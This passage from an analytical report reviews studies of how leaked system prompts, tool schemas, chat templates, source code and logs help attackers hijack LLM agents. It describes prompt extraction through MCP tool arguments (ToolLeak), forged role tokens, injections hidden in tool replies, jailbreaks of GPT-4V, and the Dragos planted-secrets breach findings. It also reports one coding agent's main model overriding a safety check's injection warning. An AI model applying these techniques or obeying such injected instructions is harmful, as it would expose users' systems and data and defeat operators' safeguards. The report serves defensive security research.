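| Trae | 1% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 43% | 35% | 20% |
| **Average** | **20%** | **70%** | **71%** | **50%** |

The adversarial utility of the exact prompt averaged 50 points and ranged from 10 on Cline to 87 on Cursor. The related version was just as useful on average, so an operator who rewrites a leaked prompt may gain little if the new one resembles the old one. Differences between the two versions on a single agent, such as the less accurate prompt's 15-point lead on Copilot, give an idea of how much chance affects the results.

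These numbers are better evidence than ExtraHerO's because the same automated procedure ran with and without the leak. There are still two reasons to be cautious about the 50 points. The internal prompts included the definitions of the agents' tools, so the test can't show how much the operator's written instructions contributed alone. There was also no arm that gave the attacker an unrelated agent's prompt, which might also have taught it what a convincing tool description looks like.

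The 20% figure may also understate what a skilled attacker can do without the prompt. The handwritten attack reached 50%, and on Copilot and Trae it beat the automated attack that had the exact prompt. But it came from the same earlier project that leaked the agents' prompts, so its designers may have benefited from them. More practice also helped the attacker with the exact prompt, whose average rose from 70% to 87% when it tuned its description on eight sample requests instead of two. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether extra practice would also help an attacker without the prompt.

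### The 2023 attack on GPT-4V

In an earlier paper, *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a model to search a stolen prompt for weak points. They attacked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images and that OpenAI had trained not to identify real people in photographs.

Researchers first extracted GPT-4V's system prompt by showing the model a random image and an unfinished conversation in which a user asked for the prompt, then asking it to complete the text. This worked 72% of the time. They then gave the prompt back to GPT-4V and had it analyse the weaknesses and write a jailbreak. If the jailbreak failed, they showed GPT-4V the failed reply and had it write a stronger jailbreak.

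The test used 100 photographs of well-known people, and any real person's name in the reply counted as a success, even the wrong one. Neither a plain question nor a standard jailbreak that dictated the first words of the answer and banned the usual words of refusal ever worked. The jailbreaks based on the stolen prompt succeeded 59% of the time in English, 5% in Chinese and 0% in Thai. In English, the name was correct in 52% of cases. After the researchers edited the jailbreaks by hand, success rose to 99% in English, 82% in Chinese and 54% in Thai.

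The 99% figure is weak evidence of the leak's value, because the manual edits added invented scenarios that the standard jailbreak lacked, and the researchers didn't try such scenarios without the stolen prompt. In a smaller but more relevant test, the procedure produced a working jailbreak within two rounds in 27% of attempts with the prompt (39% according to another part of the paper) and in none without it. But Wu and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made, and two rounds is a very short search.

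Attackers can now try many more attacks against a system. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. An attacker with that many tries can discover by experiment some of what a leaked prompt would have revealed. The same study found that a ready-made database of attack strategies helped a weaker attacking model more than a stronger one. Leaked prompts might also help weaker attackers more, although the study didn't test them.

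The models have also changed. GPT-4V revealed its prompt in response to one well-designed message, whereas the newest models from the leading companies mostly did not reveal the secret that Serpa and colleagues planted. Neither ExtraHerO's injection test nor *QueryIPI* used a model from this generation, so we don't know how much knowing the system prompt helps attackers today.

### What an attacker can learn from a prompt

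Knowing the system prompt most directly helps attackers find exceptions to its rules. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, the automated attacker CRAFT played airline customers who wanted something the policy forbade, such as cancelling a basic economy ticket after a change of plans. CRAFT could find exceptions in the policy for customers with insurance and for flights the airline had cancelled. It claimed that one of these applied and avoided mentioning the type of ticket.

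With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of conversations, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who made the forbidden request with no special strategy. Without the component that picked out the relevant policy rules, CRAFT still planned its deception but succeeded 55% of the time, so the policy extracts added about 15 points. With four tries per task, they added 10 points (85% against 75%). The experiment had only 20 tasks, so both estimates of the extracts' effect are rough.

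This benefit depends on the agent believing what the customer says. If the agent has to check the insurance in the booking system, a customer who knows about the exception still can't use it without a valid policy. The airline could then publish the rule, and false claims would be no more likely to succeed.

A prompt may also show which instruction takes priority when two conflict. The invented bank's policy documents, for instance, override its limit of one refund a year, so an attacker would want to make a false claim look like part of one of those documents. Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that if a prompt allows fuller answers in an "educational context", an attacker could pretend to be in a classroom, though they didn't test this.

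However, the model may not follow the order of priority written in its prompt. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* describes a defensive prompt that ranked the airline's policy above the other system instructions and put the user's request last, but this did not reliably stop the attacks. An attacker who learns the written ranking may therefore learn little about how the model will behave.

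Knowing the system prompt's format and style can help attackers imitate it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes hidden instructions in scientific papers, meant to disrupt reviewers who ask a model to write their reviews. After trying dozens of markup tags on Claude 3.5, the researchers studied its system prompt, which was already public, and wrote an injection based on its structure. In all 40 requests, the model dropped the review and responded to what looked like a personal crisis.

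The case suggests that the format helped, but the paper doesn't compare the same message with and without it. The message's content may have mattered more, since it is reasonable for a model to prioritize a possible emergency over a review. Ye and colleagues found that system tags placed late in a prompt don't make a model represent the text after them as system text, so copying the format may not be enough.

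### Boundary markers

Some operators put markers around the user's text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in a message to make the text after it appear to be outside the data. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the markers at random from a list for each request.

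They also estimate what it would be worth to steal the list. Suppose it contains *n* pairs of markers, and an attack that uses the wrong pair still succeeds with average probability *p*. Their formulas are:

success with the list = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*

success without the list = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*

Knowing the leaked list raises the attacker's chance of success by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of marker pairs. With 100 pairs and *p* = 5%, the chance rises from 4.95% to 5.95%. With a single fixed pair, the formulas give an increase of 100 percentage points. But they assume that an attack with the right marker always succeeds, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. A model trained to resist injections might ignore the extra instructions even when the marker is right.

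Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair of markers for every request, so an attacker can't reuse a marker that the model reveals. On Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the success rate of one disguised injection from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 50-point improvement on Llama must have a cause other than preventing attackers from reusing stolen markers, because the injection was a fixed text that never contained a stolen marker, and the model revealed no markers in any of those runs. The cause may be that the new markers are longer or look different. Dorzhiev and Liu didn't test an attacker who collects a marker from one reply and uses it in the next request, which is the attack their design is meant to stop.

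The tests do show why replacing a secret can work better than hiding it. Under both designs, the model repeated its markers every time an attacker asked. The attacker could reuse a marker from the old design whenever it came up again, but a marker from the new design was already useless. An operator can't keep replacing a refund policy this way, because it has to stay the same from one customer to the next.

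### Why a leaked prompt may add little

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and resist injections, so many of a model's restrictions are in its weights rather than its system prompt. In their test, Serpa and colleagues instructed every model to protect a code, but only some obeyed. The differences must have come from the models or from filters added by the companies that host them. An attacker who read the instructions would have learned that a model was supposed to protect the code, but not whether it would.

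The same system prompt can protect one model much better than another. In tests of defences, Wu and colleagues gave the open LLaVA-1.5 models a system prompt with detailed rules against identifying people, then asked directly who was in a photograph. In one version of the 13-billion-parameter model, the rules cut the share of replies that named someone from 67.1% to 8.2%. In the matching version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the share fell only from 76.5% to 63.5%. An attacker could not have learned which model was easier to manipulate by reading the prompt, but might have found out by asking a single question about a photograph.

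An attacker can also learn rules from refusals. If the bank's agent tells a customer that she has already had her one refund this year, it has disclosed the limit. Operators can make refusals vaguer, but honest customers then won't know what to do next. Attackers can often succeed against a weak agent without learning the rules. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50% of the airline conversations and simple insistence in 47.5%, with no analysis of the policy. A leak can't add much to an attack that already works most of the time, and it may not help much against a model that resists nearly everything.

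Comparing agents whose prompts are public with those whose prompts are secret partly tests whether secrecy matters. Cline, one of the coding agents in Xie and colleagues' study, is open source, so its prompt was never secret. When the attacking model was given the exact prompts, the attack worked about as often on Cline (71%) as on Copilot (70%) and Trae (73%). Without the prompt, it worked far more often on Cline (61%) than on any of the other agents. The attacking model may have seen Cline's prompt during training and so been able to use it even when it wasn't provided. Another possible explanation is that Cline's instructions are easier to get round. Testing one agent before and after its operator published the prompt, with the same model and tools, would help to separate these explanations.

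## What do tool schemas, names and source code add?

An attack on a chatbot can succeed if the model writes something it shouldn't, but an attack on an agent usually has to make the model call a particular tool with arguments the tool will accept. To steal from the invented bank with an injection hidden in an uploaded letter, an attacker would have to make the agent call the crediting tool with the attacker's account number, an amount under $100 and a valid reason code.

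Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Learning to Inject* that injections are harder to automate than jailbreaks. A program searching for a jailbreak can measure whether each change to the wording makes an agreeable answer more likely. A tool call is either right or wrong, and almost all random attempts are wrong, so a program searching for an injection can't tell whether it is getting closer. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes a scoring rule that gives partial credit. In one example, the attacker wants an agent to log three particular medical readings. A call to the wrong tool scores 0, the right tool with no arguments scores 0.40, the right tool with two of the three readings correct scores 0.82, and only an exact match scores 1.

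An attacker who has the tool schema could skip part of this search by putting the tool's name and arguments in the injection. But the model already has the schema. If an injection asks for a payment in ordinary words, the model can pick the tool and fill in the arguments itself, as it does for a real customer, so the attacker may not need to know them.

### The names of the user and the model

The smallest leak researchers have tested is a name. Many injections are written to look like a message from the user to the model, and real names might make them more convincing.

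*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated environment that many later studies have reused. Its agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and Slack messages, and some of the text they read contains injections. There are 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. Software then checks whether the attacker's action, such as a bank transfer, took place. Giving the correct names of both the user and the model raised the attack's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, and wrong guesses lowered it. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that the attacks of the time "benefit only marginally from side information".

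*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* describes a repeat of the test on AgentDojo's banking agent, using GPT-4o. The injection asked the agent to email the customer's personal data to the attacker:

| Names used in the injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None ("the user" and "the model") | 12.69% |
| Wrong user name | 11.1% |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% |
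| Correct user name | 15.8% |
| Correct model name | 14.25% |
| Both names correct | 16.79% |

Knowing both names helps the attacker by about 4 points. This agrees in direction with the 2024 result, but the experiment looks too small to settle the matter. The researchers had 16 banking tasks and four versions of the injected request, which makes 64 combinations. If they used all 64 here, a difference of 1.6 points is a single case, and the 4-point gain is two or three cases.

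Names are also hard to keep secret. Someone who sends a malicious email often knows the recipient's name, and many companies announce which model they use.

### The names of tools

AgentDojo also includes a ready-made attack, "tool knowledge", for someone who knows the agent's tools. Its injections can specify which functions to call and in what order. Chen and colleagues compared this template with five others, including "important instructions", an urgent message that claims to come from the user and describes the attacker's task in plain words.

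They also built an automated attack called AutoInject. A small language model writes a string of up to 30 tokens, which the attacker adds to a fixed template that doesn't list any tool calls. AutoInject tries several strings on the target and adjusts the small model to produce more like the best ones. When every string fails, a second model judges which came closest to working, so the small model can still be adjusted.

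| Target | Important instructions | Tool knowledge | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.01% | 4.64% | 39.62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.87% | 11.91% | 50.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60% | 15.49% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.22% | 20.48% | 47.97% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.17% | 0.64% | 11.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 3.37% | 5.69% | 12.59% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B (hardest tasks only) | 0.00% | 3.12% | 21.88% |

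The tool knowledge template did worse than the plain-language one on four of the seven models. Its biggest lead was on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injections, where it succeeded in one more of the 32 cases, a difference of about 3 percentage points.

These figures provide no evidence that naming the tools helps, but they compare two different templates rather than one template with and without the names. Function names may even make an attack less effective, because a real user would rarely write them. Ye and colleagues found that agents obeyed injected commands more often when the surrounding text resembled a user's.

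AutoInject beat both templates on every model, but it had up to 260 tries for each pairing of tasks. It also had some information about the victim, because it received the user's task as well as the attacker's goal. When Chen and colleagues replaced the trained model with random changes to the string, keeping the scoring and the number of tries the same, the search still succeeded 34% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of AutoInject's lead over the templates on that model therefore seems to come from repeated attempts with feedback, which don't require a leaked schema.

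Knowledge of the tools helps more when the attacker's own tool has to compete with them. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool's provider rewrites its name and description so that agents choose it over rival tools. With DeepSeek as the agent's model, an attacker who could see all the rival tools and some sample user requests got the agent to choose the malicious tool 81.6% of the time. An attacker with access to only one tool succeeded about 73% of the time, and one who knew nothing about the schemas, the rivals or the requests still succeeded about 60% of the time.

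This comparison is cleaner than the one between templates because the same method ran with more and less information. The full set of information added about 20 points. The tools were only part of that set, so their share must be smaller or depend on also having the sample requests.

An attacker who hasn't seen a company's schemas can sometimes still invent a tool name that gets an agent to call a malicious tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports on malicious tools that an attacker adds to the tools an agent can use. Across three models and four kinds of task, agents never called a tool with a neutral name and a bland description. They called one whose name sounded like ordinary business software 39% of the time, even though its description contained no hidden instructions. The rate ranged from 12% to 55% across models.

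### Message formats

Each model has its own set of role tags, called a *chat template*. An attacker who knows these tags can put them in a web page or an email so that the injected text looks like a separate message with more authority.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested this on six open models whose templates are public. They put an attention-grabbing opening inside forged system markers and the malicious command inside forged user markers. They also attacked each model with templates that belonged to other models. The wrong templates serve as a decoy, which most leak experiments lack. The table gives averages of the results for individual models, on AgentDojo and on a second set of simulated agent tasks called InjecAgent:

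| Test | Plain injection | Another model's template | The model's own template |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5.2% | 8.9% | 32.4% |
| InjecAgent | 15.1% | 11.4% | 45.7% |

The right template raised injection success by 27 points on AgentDojo and 31 on InjecAgent, while the wrong ones raised it by about 4 points on AgentDojo and lowered it by about 4 on InjecAgent. Official-looking formatting therefore can't explain the gain. This is good evidence that a correct technical detail can make an injection much more effective.

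However, an operator can't easily keep this detail secret. Developers publish the templates of their open models, and those templates often work on the same company's closed models. On AgentDojo, plain injections succeeded against GPT-4o 6.4% of the time, and injections that used the template of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open model, succeeded 40.1% of the time. The success rate against Grok 3 rose from 8.2% to 37.0% with Grok 2's template. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose only from 8.2% to 10.3% with the template of Google's open Gemma 3.

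Hiding which model an agent uses doesn't help much either. Chang and colleagues put the markers of many models into one injection, which worked better than a plain injection on all three models they tested.

These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that adding system tags late in a prompt has no effect. One possible reason is that Chang and colleagues put the command itself inside user markers. Another is a difference in the software around the model. A genuine marker is usually a single reserved token, which ordinary text is not supposed to produce. If an attacker types the same characters into an email, some software converts them into the reserved token and some splits them into ordinary tokens.

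*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) reports that the gap in attack success ranged from 0.3 points in one attack on Qwen3-8B to 65.5 points in one on GLM-4.5. The main test counted an attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool at all. When the call also had to include every mandatory argument, the gap stayed above 40 points on three of the models, so the forged markers could produce usable calls.

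An operator could therefore remove much of the template's value to attackers on some models, though perhaps not all, by making sure that outside text never becomes a reserved token. Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their forged templates, which should have spoiled many of the markers, and the injections still worked better than plain ones.

They also tried adding text that imitated the model's own preparation for a tool call. This text named the real tools on InjecAgent but mentioned only "certain tools" on AgentDojo. The average gain over the basic forged template was 7 points with the real names and 9 points without them. The two sets of tasks differ, so this isn't a direct test, but again the gain doesn't appear to have come from the names.

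### ToolLeak

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, by Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of how a leak can lead to a hijack. They attacked six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They first extracted the agents' internal prompts, then used those prompts to design an attack that makes an agent run a harmful command.

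The extraction method, ToolLeak, exploits the way a model fills in a tool's arguments. Programmers can connect outside tools to these agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The attacker installs the agent on their own computer and connects a tool whose schema lists the system prompt as an argument. When the agent calls the tool, the model fills in its system prompt, as it would fill in a city's name for a weather service, and the attacker reads it in the tool call.

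The attacker doesn't ask the model in conversation to reveal anything, so its training to refuse such requests is less likely to take effect. The attacker also doesn't need access to a victim's computer, because every customer has the same built-in prompt.

Xie and colleagues first tried ToolLeak on simulated agents they built from prompts in a public collection. The extracted text's average similarity to the original ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the agent. None of the nine older attacks scored above 0.70 on any agent.

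They then attacked the real products in 25 combinations of agent and model. ToolLeak recovered the most text in 18 combinations. Older attacks did better in two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method recovered anything in the other five, four of which used GPT-5.

The scores for the real products are hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues didn't have the true prompts, so they pooled the sentences recovered by all the methods and scored each method on the share of the pool it had recovered. ToolLeak often recovered every sentence in the pool, which gave it a perfect score however much of the prompt was still missing. They did read the extracted text and found recognisable role descriptions, tool schemas and safety rules. Cline is open source, so they could also have compared at least one extraction with the original.

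### Did the recovered prompts make the hijack work?

In the second phase, the victim, who has connected a tool that the attacker controls, asks the agent to write a maze game. The tool's description leads the agent to call the tool before doing anything else. The tool's reply contains an instruction to run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program.

Xie and colleagues used the recovered prompts to adapt this attack to each agent. They inserted the name of the agent's command-running tool, copied the formatting of its prompt, and avoided phrases that made the agent refuse. Otherwise, the attack followed the same template for all six agents.

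On the older releases of the agents, the attack succeeded in 73% of attempts on average across the 25 combinations. When the researchers put the same content in the tool's description and did not use the reply, the average fell to 10%. An attack adapted from AgentDojo, also placed in the description, never succeeded.

The first two versions both drew on the leaked prompts, so the 63-point difference between them measures the value of using the tool's reply. The AgentDojo attack didn't draw on the leaked prompts, but it also had different wording and didn't use the reply. Xie and colleagues call extraction a prerequisite in their two case studies, but none of their experiments removed only the leaked details, so the study can't show how much the recovered prompts contributed.

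The small amount of tailoring suggests that much of the attack's success came from the shared template. An attacker with a copy of the agent might also learn the command tool's name by asking for a harmless command and watching the screen. In *QueryIPI*, however, having the internal prompts added 50 points on average. The attacker there had to put everything into the tool's description, where the exact wording may matter more.

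An operator can't rely on one model's resistance to prompt extraction. No method extracted the prompt from Cursor with GPT-5, but the hijack still succeeded in nine of ten attempts. Other models had disclosed Cursor's prompt, so an attacker can switch to one of them to extract it.

The recovered prompts also showed that Trae and Cline had explicit restrictions on running commands, while Cursor had nothing comparable. Xie and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate on Trae and Cline to these restrictions. The difference is clearest with GPT-5, where the attack succeeded 20% of the time on both Trae and Cline and 90% of the time on Cursor. But with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the attack worked every time on both Cline and Cursor, so Cline's restrictions made no difference. An attacker who had read the prompts would know to try Cursor first, but one who hadn't would learn the same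 thing from ten attempts on each agent.

### Newer releases of the coding agents

Xie and colleagues later repeated the attack on newer releases of five of the agents. Cursor and Claude Code now give the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the malicious description doesn't reach it.

| Agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 100% | 20% |
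| Claude Code | 70% | 0% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the improvement on Cursor and Claude Code must come from changes to the agents. This defence works even if an attacker knows about it, because the attacker still can't get the description to the model.

Some newer models also helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt, even on Cline and Windsurf, which still showed the model full descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae. The results for the two Claude models suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the change in the agents, although Xie and colleagues call that change decisive and the models' own resistance insufficient. Each combination had at most ten attempts, and an attacker who redesigned the attack for the new releases might do better.

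### What source code adds

Source code shows details that a prompt may omit, such as the software's components and the checks it makes before running a command. Claude Code, for example, had a smaller model inspect commands before running them. In one of Xie and colleagues' case studies, the smaller model correctly flagged the attacker's command as an injection and passed the warning to the main model. The main model had already read the attacker's instructions, and it treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

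Xie and colleagues attacked the running product and discovered that the main model could overrule the check. They don't mention using the product's source code, though someone reading it might have noticed the same weakness.

Knowing the name of a component can help an attacker far more than knowing the name of a user or a tool. *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on applications that look up stored documents before answering. In these applications, a *retriever* turns the request and the documents into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the request's.

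In one example, an attacker wants a database assistant to delete records, but a filter blocks messages that ask for deletion. The attacker first extracts some of the stored documents and finds one that contains a deletion command. The attacker then asks the assistant to perform "the same operation" on other records, adding words that lead the retriever to pick that document. The filter doesn't block this message because it never mentions deletion.

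The attacker finds the right words by testing them on their own retriever. When that retriever was the same as the application's, the attack brought up the intended document 100% of the time. With other retrievers, the rate was between 30% and 44%, depending on how similar they were to the application's. Knowing which retriever the application used therefore raised the success rate by at least 56 percentage points.

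The retriever's name is so useful here because anyone can download the retrievers in this test. An attacker who learns the name can get an exact copy and keep adjusting the words until they work. Once the attacker had some of the stored documents, extracting more raised the success of the best search method only from 77% to 81%.

These figures cover only the retrieval step, not the whole hijack. Zhang and colleagues also note that the documentation for some applications describes their retrievers, so an attacker may not need the source code to identify them.

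Keeping source code closed didn't clearly protect the coding agents. On the older releases, the hijack succeeded in 80% of attempts on Cline, which is open source. The rates on the closed agents were 60% for Trae, 65% for Claude Code, 80% for Windsurf and 87% for Cursor. The lowest rate, 48%, was on Copilot, whose chat extension Microsoft had made open source in June 2025. The agents ran different sets of models, which makes their rates hard to compare. The researchers had already extracted prompts from the closed products, so this comparison covers only the secrecy of the remaining code.

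Claude Code's source became public in March 2026. Xie and colleagues seem to have tested its newer release after that, and their hijack failed in every attempt with four Claude models. Access to the code wouldn't have made this attack work, because the malicious description no longer reached the model. But the researchers weren't looking for flaws in the code, and someone who reads it might find one to exploit, such as a mistake in how the program checks which commands are safe.

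Attackers could already study much of the program before March. Claude Code runs on its users' computers, and Zheng and colleagues' comparison in January showed that people had recovered one of its internal prompts by decompiling it. The exposure may therefore have mainly saved attackers time, rather than given them something they couldn't otherwise get. To measure how much the readable source helps, researchers could give it to one group of testers, give another group only the program that customers install, allow both the same amount of time, and compare the flaws they find.

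## How do conversation logs leak, and what do they give an attacker?

A conversation log records how a deployment actually behaved, which can differ from the behavior its system prompt describes. Many logs also contain the system prompt and tool schemas, so someone who can read the logs gets the exact text without persuading the model to repeat it.

Operators and model developers keep logs partly to catch attackers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic required business customers who wanted its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect patterns of misuse across related requests without retaining the data. Anthropic later softened its rule so that companies with strict privacy policies could store the data themselves or with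 certain cloud providers. A thief would then have to steal the logs from the company or its cloud provider instead of from Anthropic.

### Open databases and shared links

Some logs leak because nobody protected them. In October 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* that 302.ai, an aggregator that gives customers access to many companies' models, had left a database open on the internet, with chat records among its files. An exposure like this shows what outsiders could have read, but not whether anyone with bad intentions found it.

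Users also publish logs by accident. Several chatbots let a user create a public link to a conversation, and a search engine that finds the link can list the page. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches, and OpenAI withdrew the option that had made them searchable. That August, Forbes reported that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. These pages can reveal a great deal about the users, but they are less useful for attacking a particular company's product, because they come from general-purpose chatbots and usually show only the messages, not the system prompt or tool schemas.

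### Two million planted secrets

Many operators rent their model from an *inference provider*, a company that runs models on its own computers. Some reach the provider through another company, such as OpenRouter. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that each of these companies can see the whole prompt and reply.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security firm Dragos, ran an experiment to find out where prompts leak along these routes, and published the results in November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November, the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique fake secrets to widely used AI services. The secrets included access keys for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service AWS, server passwords, web addresses that appeared nowhere else, and references to private code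 repositories.

The design makes the results unusually easy to interpret. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and that Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. An attempt therefore proved that someone had read that prompt and showed which route had leaked.

*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers broke into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers took every request sent in those periods. They also had keys from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, which suggests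 that they were copying traffic as it arrived instead of reading it later from a log. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

### What the thieves did with the prompts

The thieves looked for credentials and used them. In the largest breach, they tried some of the AWS keys within hours. They listed the accounts' storage folders, searched for more passwords, and tried to add their own users so they could get back in later. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. In total, the planted keys drew tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

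One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, because secrets from both were used from the same rented server. On November 1, this attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing tool, but only to check that the stolen keys still worked.

The thieves searched the prompts for passwords, as they could have done with stolen emails. None of this involved manipulating an AI system, but planted credentials can only detect people who try to use them. Dragos would not have noticed a thief who used a company's system prompt to write a jailbreak for its product, because that thief would never touch the planted credentials. The experiment shows that outsiders read prompts in bulk, but not whether any of them used the text to attack a deployment.

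Attackers may also pick up AI prompts and outputs as a by-product of ordinary break-ins, according to claims that the security company Sophos (2026) saw on underground forums. These claims are hard to check, and sellers of stolen data have reasons to exaggerate.

### Resellers and hidden steps

Some people could read the planted prompts without breaking into anything. One marketplace for AI models sends each customer's request to the reseller with the lowest price. Some resellers set low prices, turned on request logging and kept the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the servers. The same machine tested several of the AWS keys.

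Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different routing service, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The service has since told Dragos that it stopped. Even a customer who chose that service carefully could have had a stranger reading their prompts. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify.

It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. This may matter more for manipulation than the thefts do because, whatever those tokens contained, a reseller in that position can insert its own instructions into the model's input, and could put them where the operator's instructions go. It could also alter the replies on their way back. A dishonest reseller can rewrite the system prompt, so it doesn't need to study the logs to find a way past it.

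### A coding agent that published a password

*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Together AI leaked prompts through an ordinary mistake. To test software, the company had collected samples of customers' requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and stored them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published code on GitHub that included a credential for that repository.

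Together's automated scanning detected the credential and the company withdrew the change, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples. Like the thieves in the largest breach, the outsider first searched the data for credentials, then tested those they found for other services, including five that Dragos had planted. Together says it has no reason to believe the data spread further.

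### When customers had asked for no storage

Many AI services offer *zero data retention* (ZDR), a setting under which the provider is not supposed to store prompts or replies after handling a request. Some of the requests that attackers stole from the three providers had this setting on. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder can copy traffic as it arrives, before the provider would store or delete anything.

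Some providers also handled prompts in ways that customers had tried to rule out. Between July and October, computers at a Chinese AI lab opened the web addresses planted in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models, and in about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. They also opened planted addresses when Dragos used American companies that resell the lab's models, so those prompts apparently reached the lab too.

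Dragos did not name the lab in its original report. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which Dragos identified it as the Chinese company MiniMax and said it had exposed users' data even when they had opted out of storage. MiniMax says its security monitoring extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them and automatically opened some of them. The company says it has disabled this on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also says it found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties in the requests it checked.

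Automatic monitoring could explain why the links were opened. It is a less obvious explanation for why a program on a different cloud service later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. This happened only with that lab's models.

In a separate incident, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the link in a prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt. They could have had only a stored list of links, but either way somebody had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

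Zero retention also may not cover every service that handles a customer's request. OpenRouter enforces it when choosing a model provider, but not for optional plugins and tools such as web search, which other companies may operate. Dragos saw one large American provider still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

Zero retention probably helps in cases like Together's, where the thief took stored samples and not live traffic, because a request that a provider never stores can't end up in a test collection. Together has made zero retention the default for new accounts and advises customers with sensitive prompts to switch it on.

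OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, which are the addresses through which providers offer particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautions, so the number doesn't show how many endpoints had leaked. OpenRouter is now adapting the planted-secret method for regular checks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By December 1 the company had not named the three providers it dropped, which may not be the three that the attackers had broken into.

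### Tools that receive more than they need

Logs also leak when an AI system sends a tool more information than the task requires. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Grok, used as a coding agent, uploaded a programmer's entire code repository, including its history, instead of only the files it needed. The history can contain passwords that the programmer has deleted from the current version. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because the setting controlled only whether xAI could train on the code.

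An attacker can also design a tool to collect this material. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools whose names and descriptions lead an agent to hand over the user's request, the conversation so far, or the list of other installed tools. The victim first has to install the malicious tool, perhaps from a public directory. When the agent calls the tool, it puts this information in the arguments, and the tool's code sends them to the attacker. ToolLeak, the attack on coding agents described in the previous section, uses the same weakness to get the agent's system prompt.

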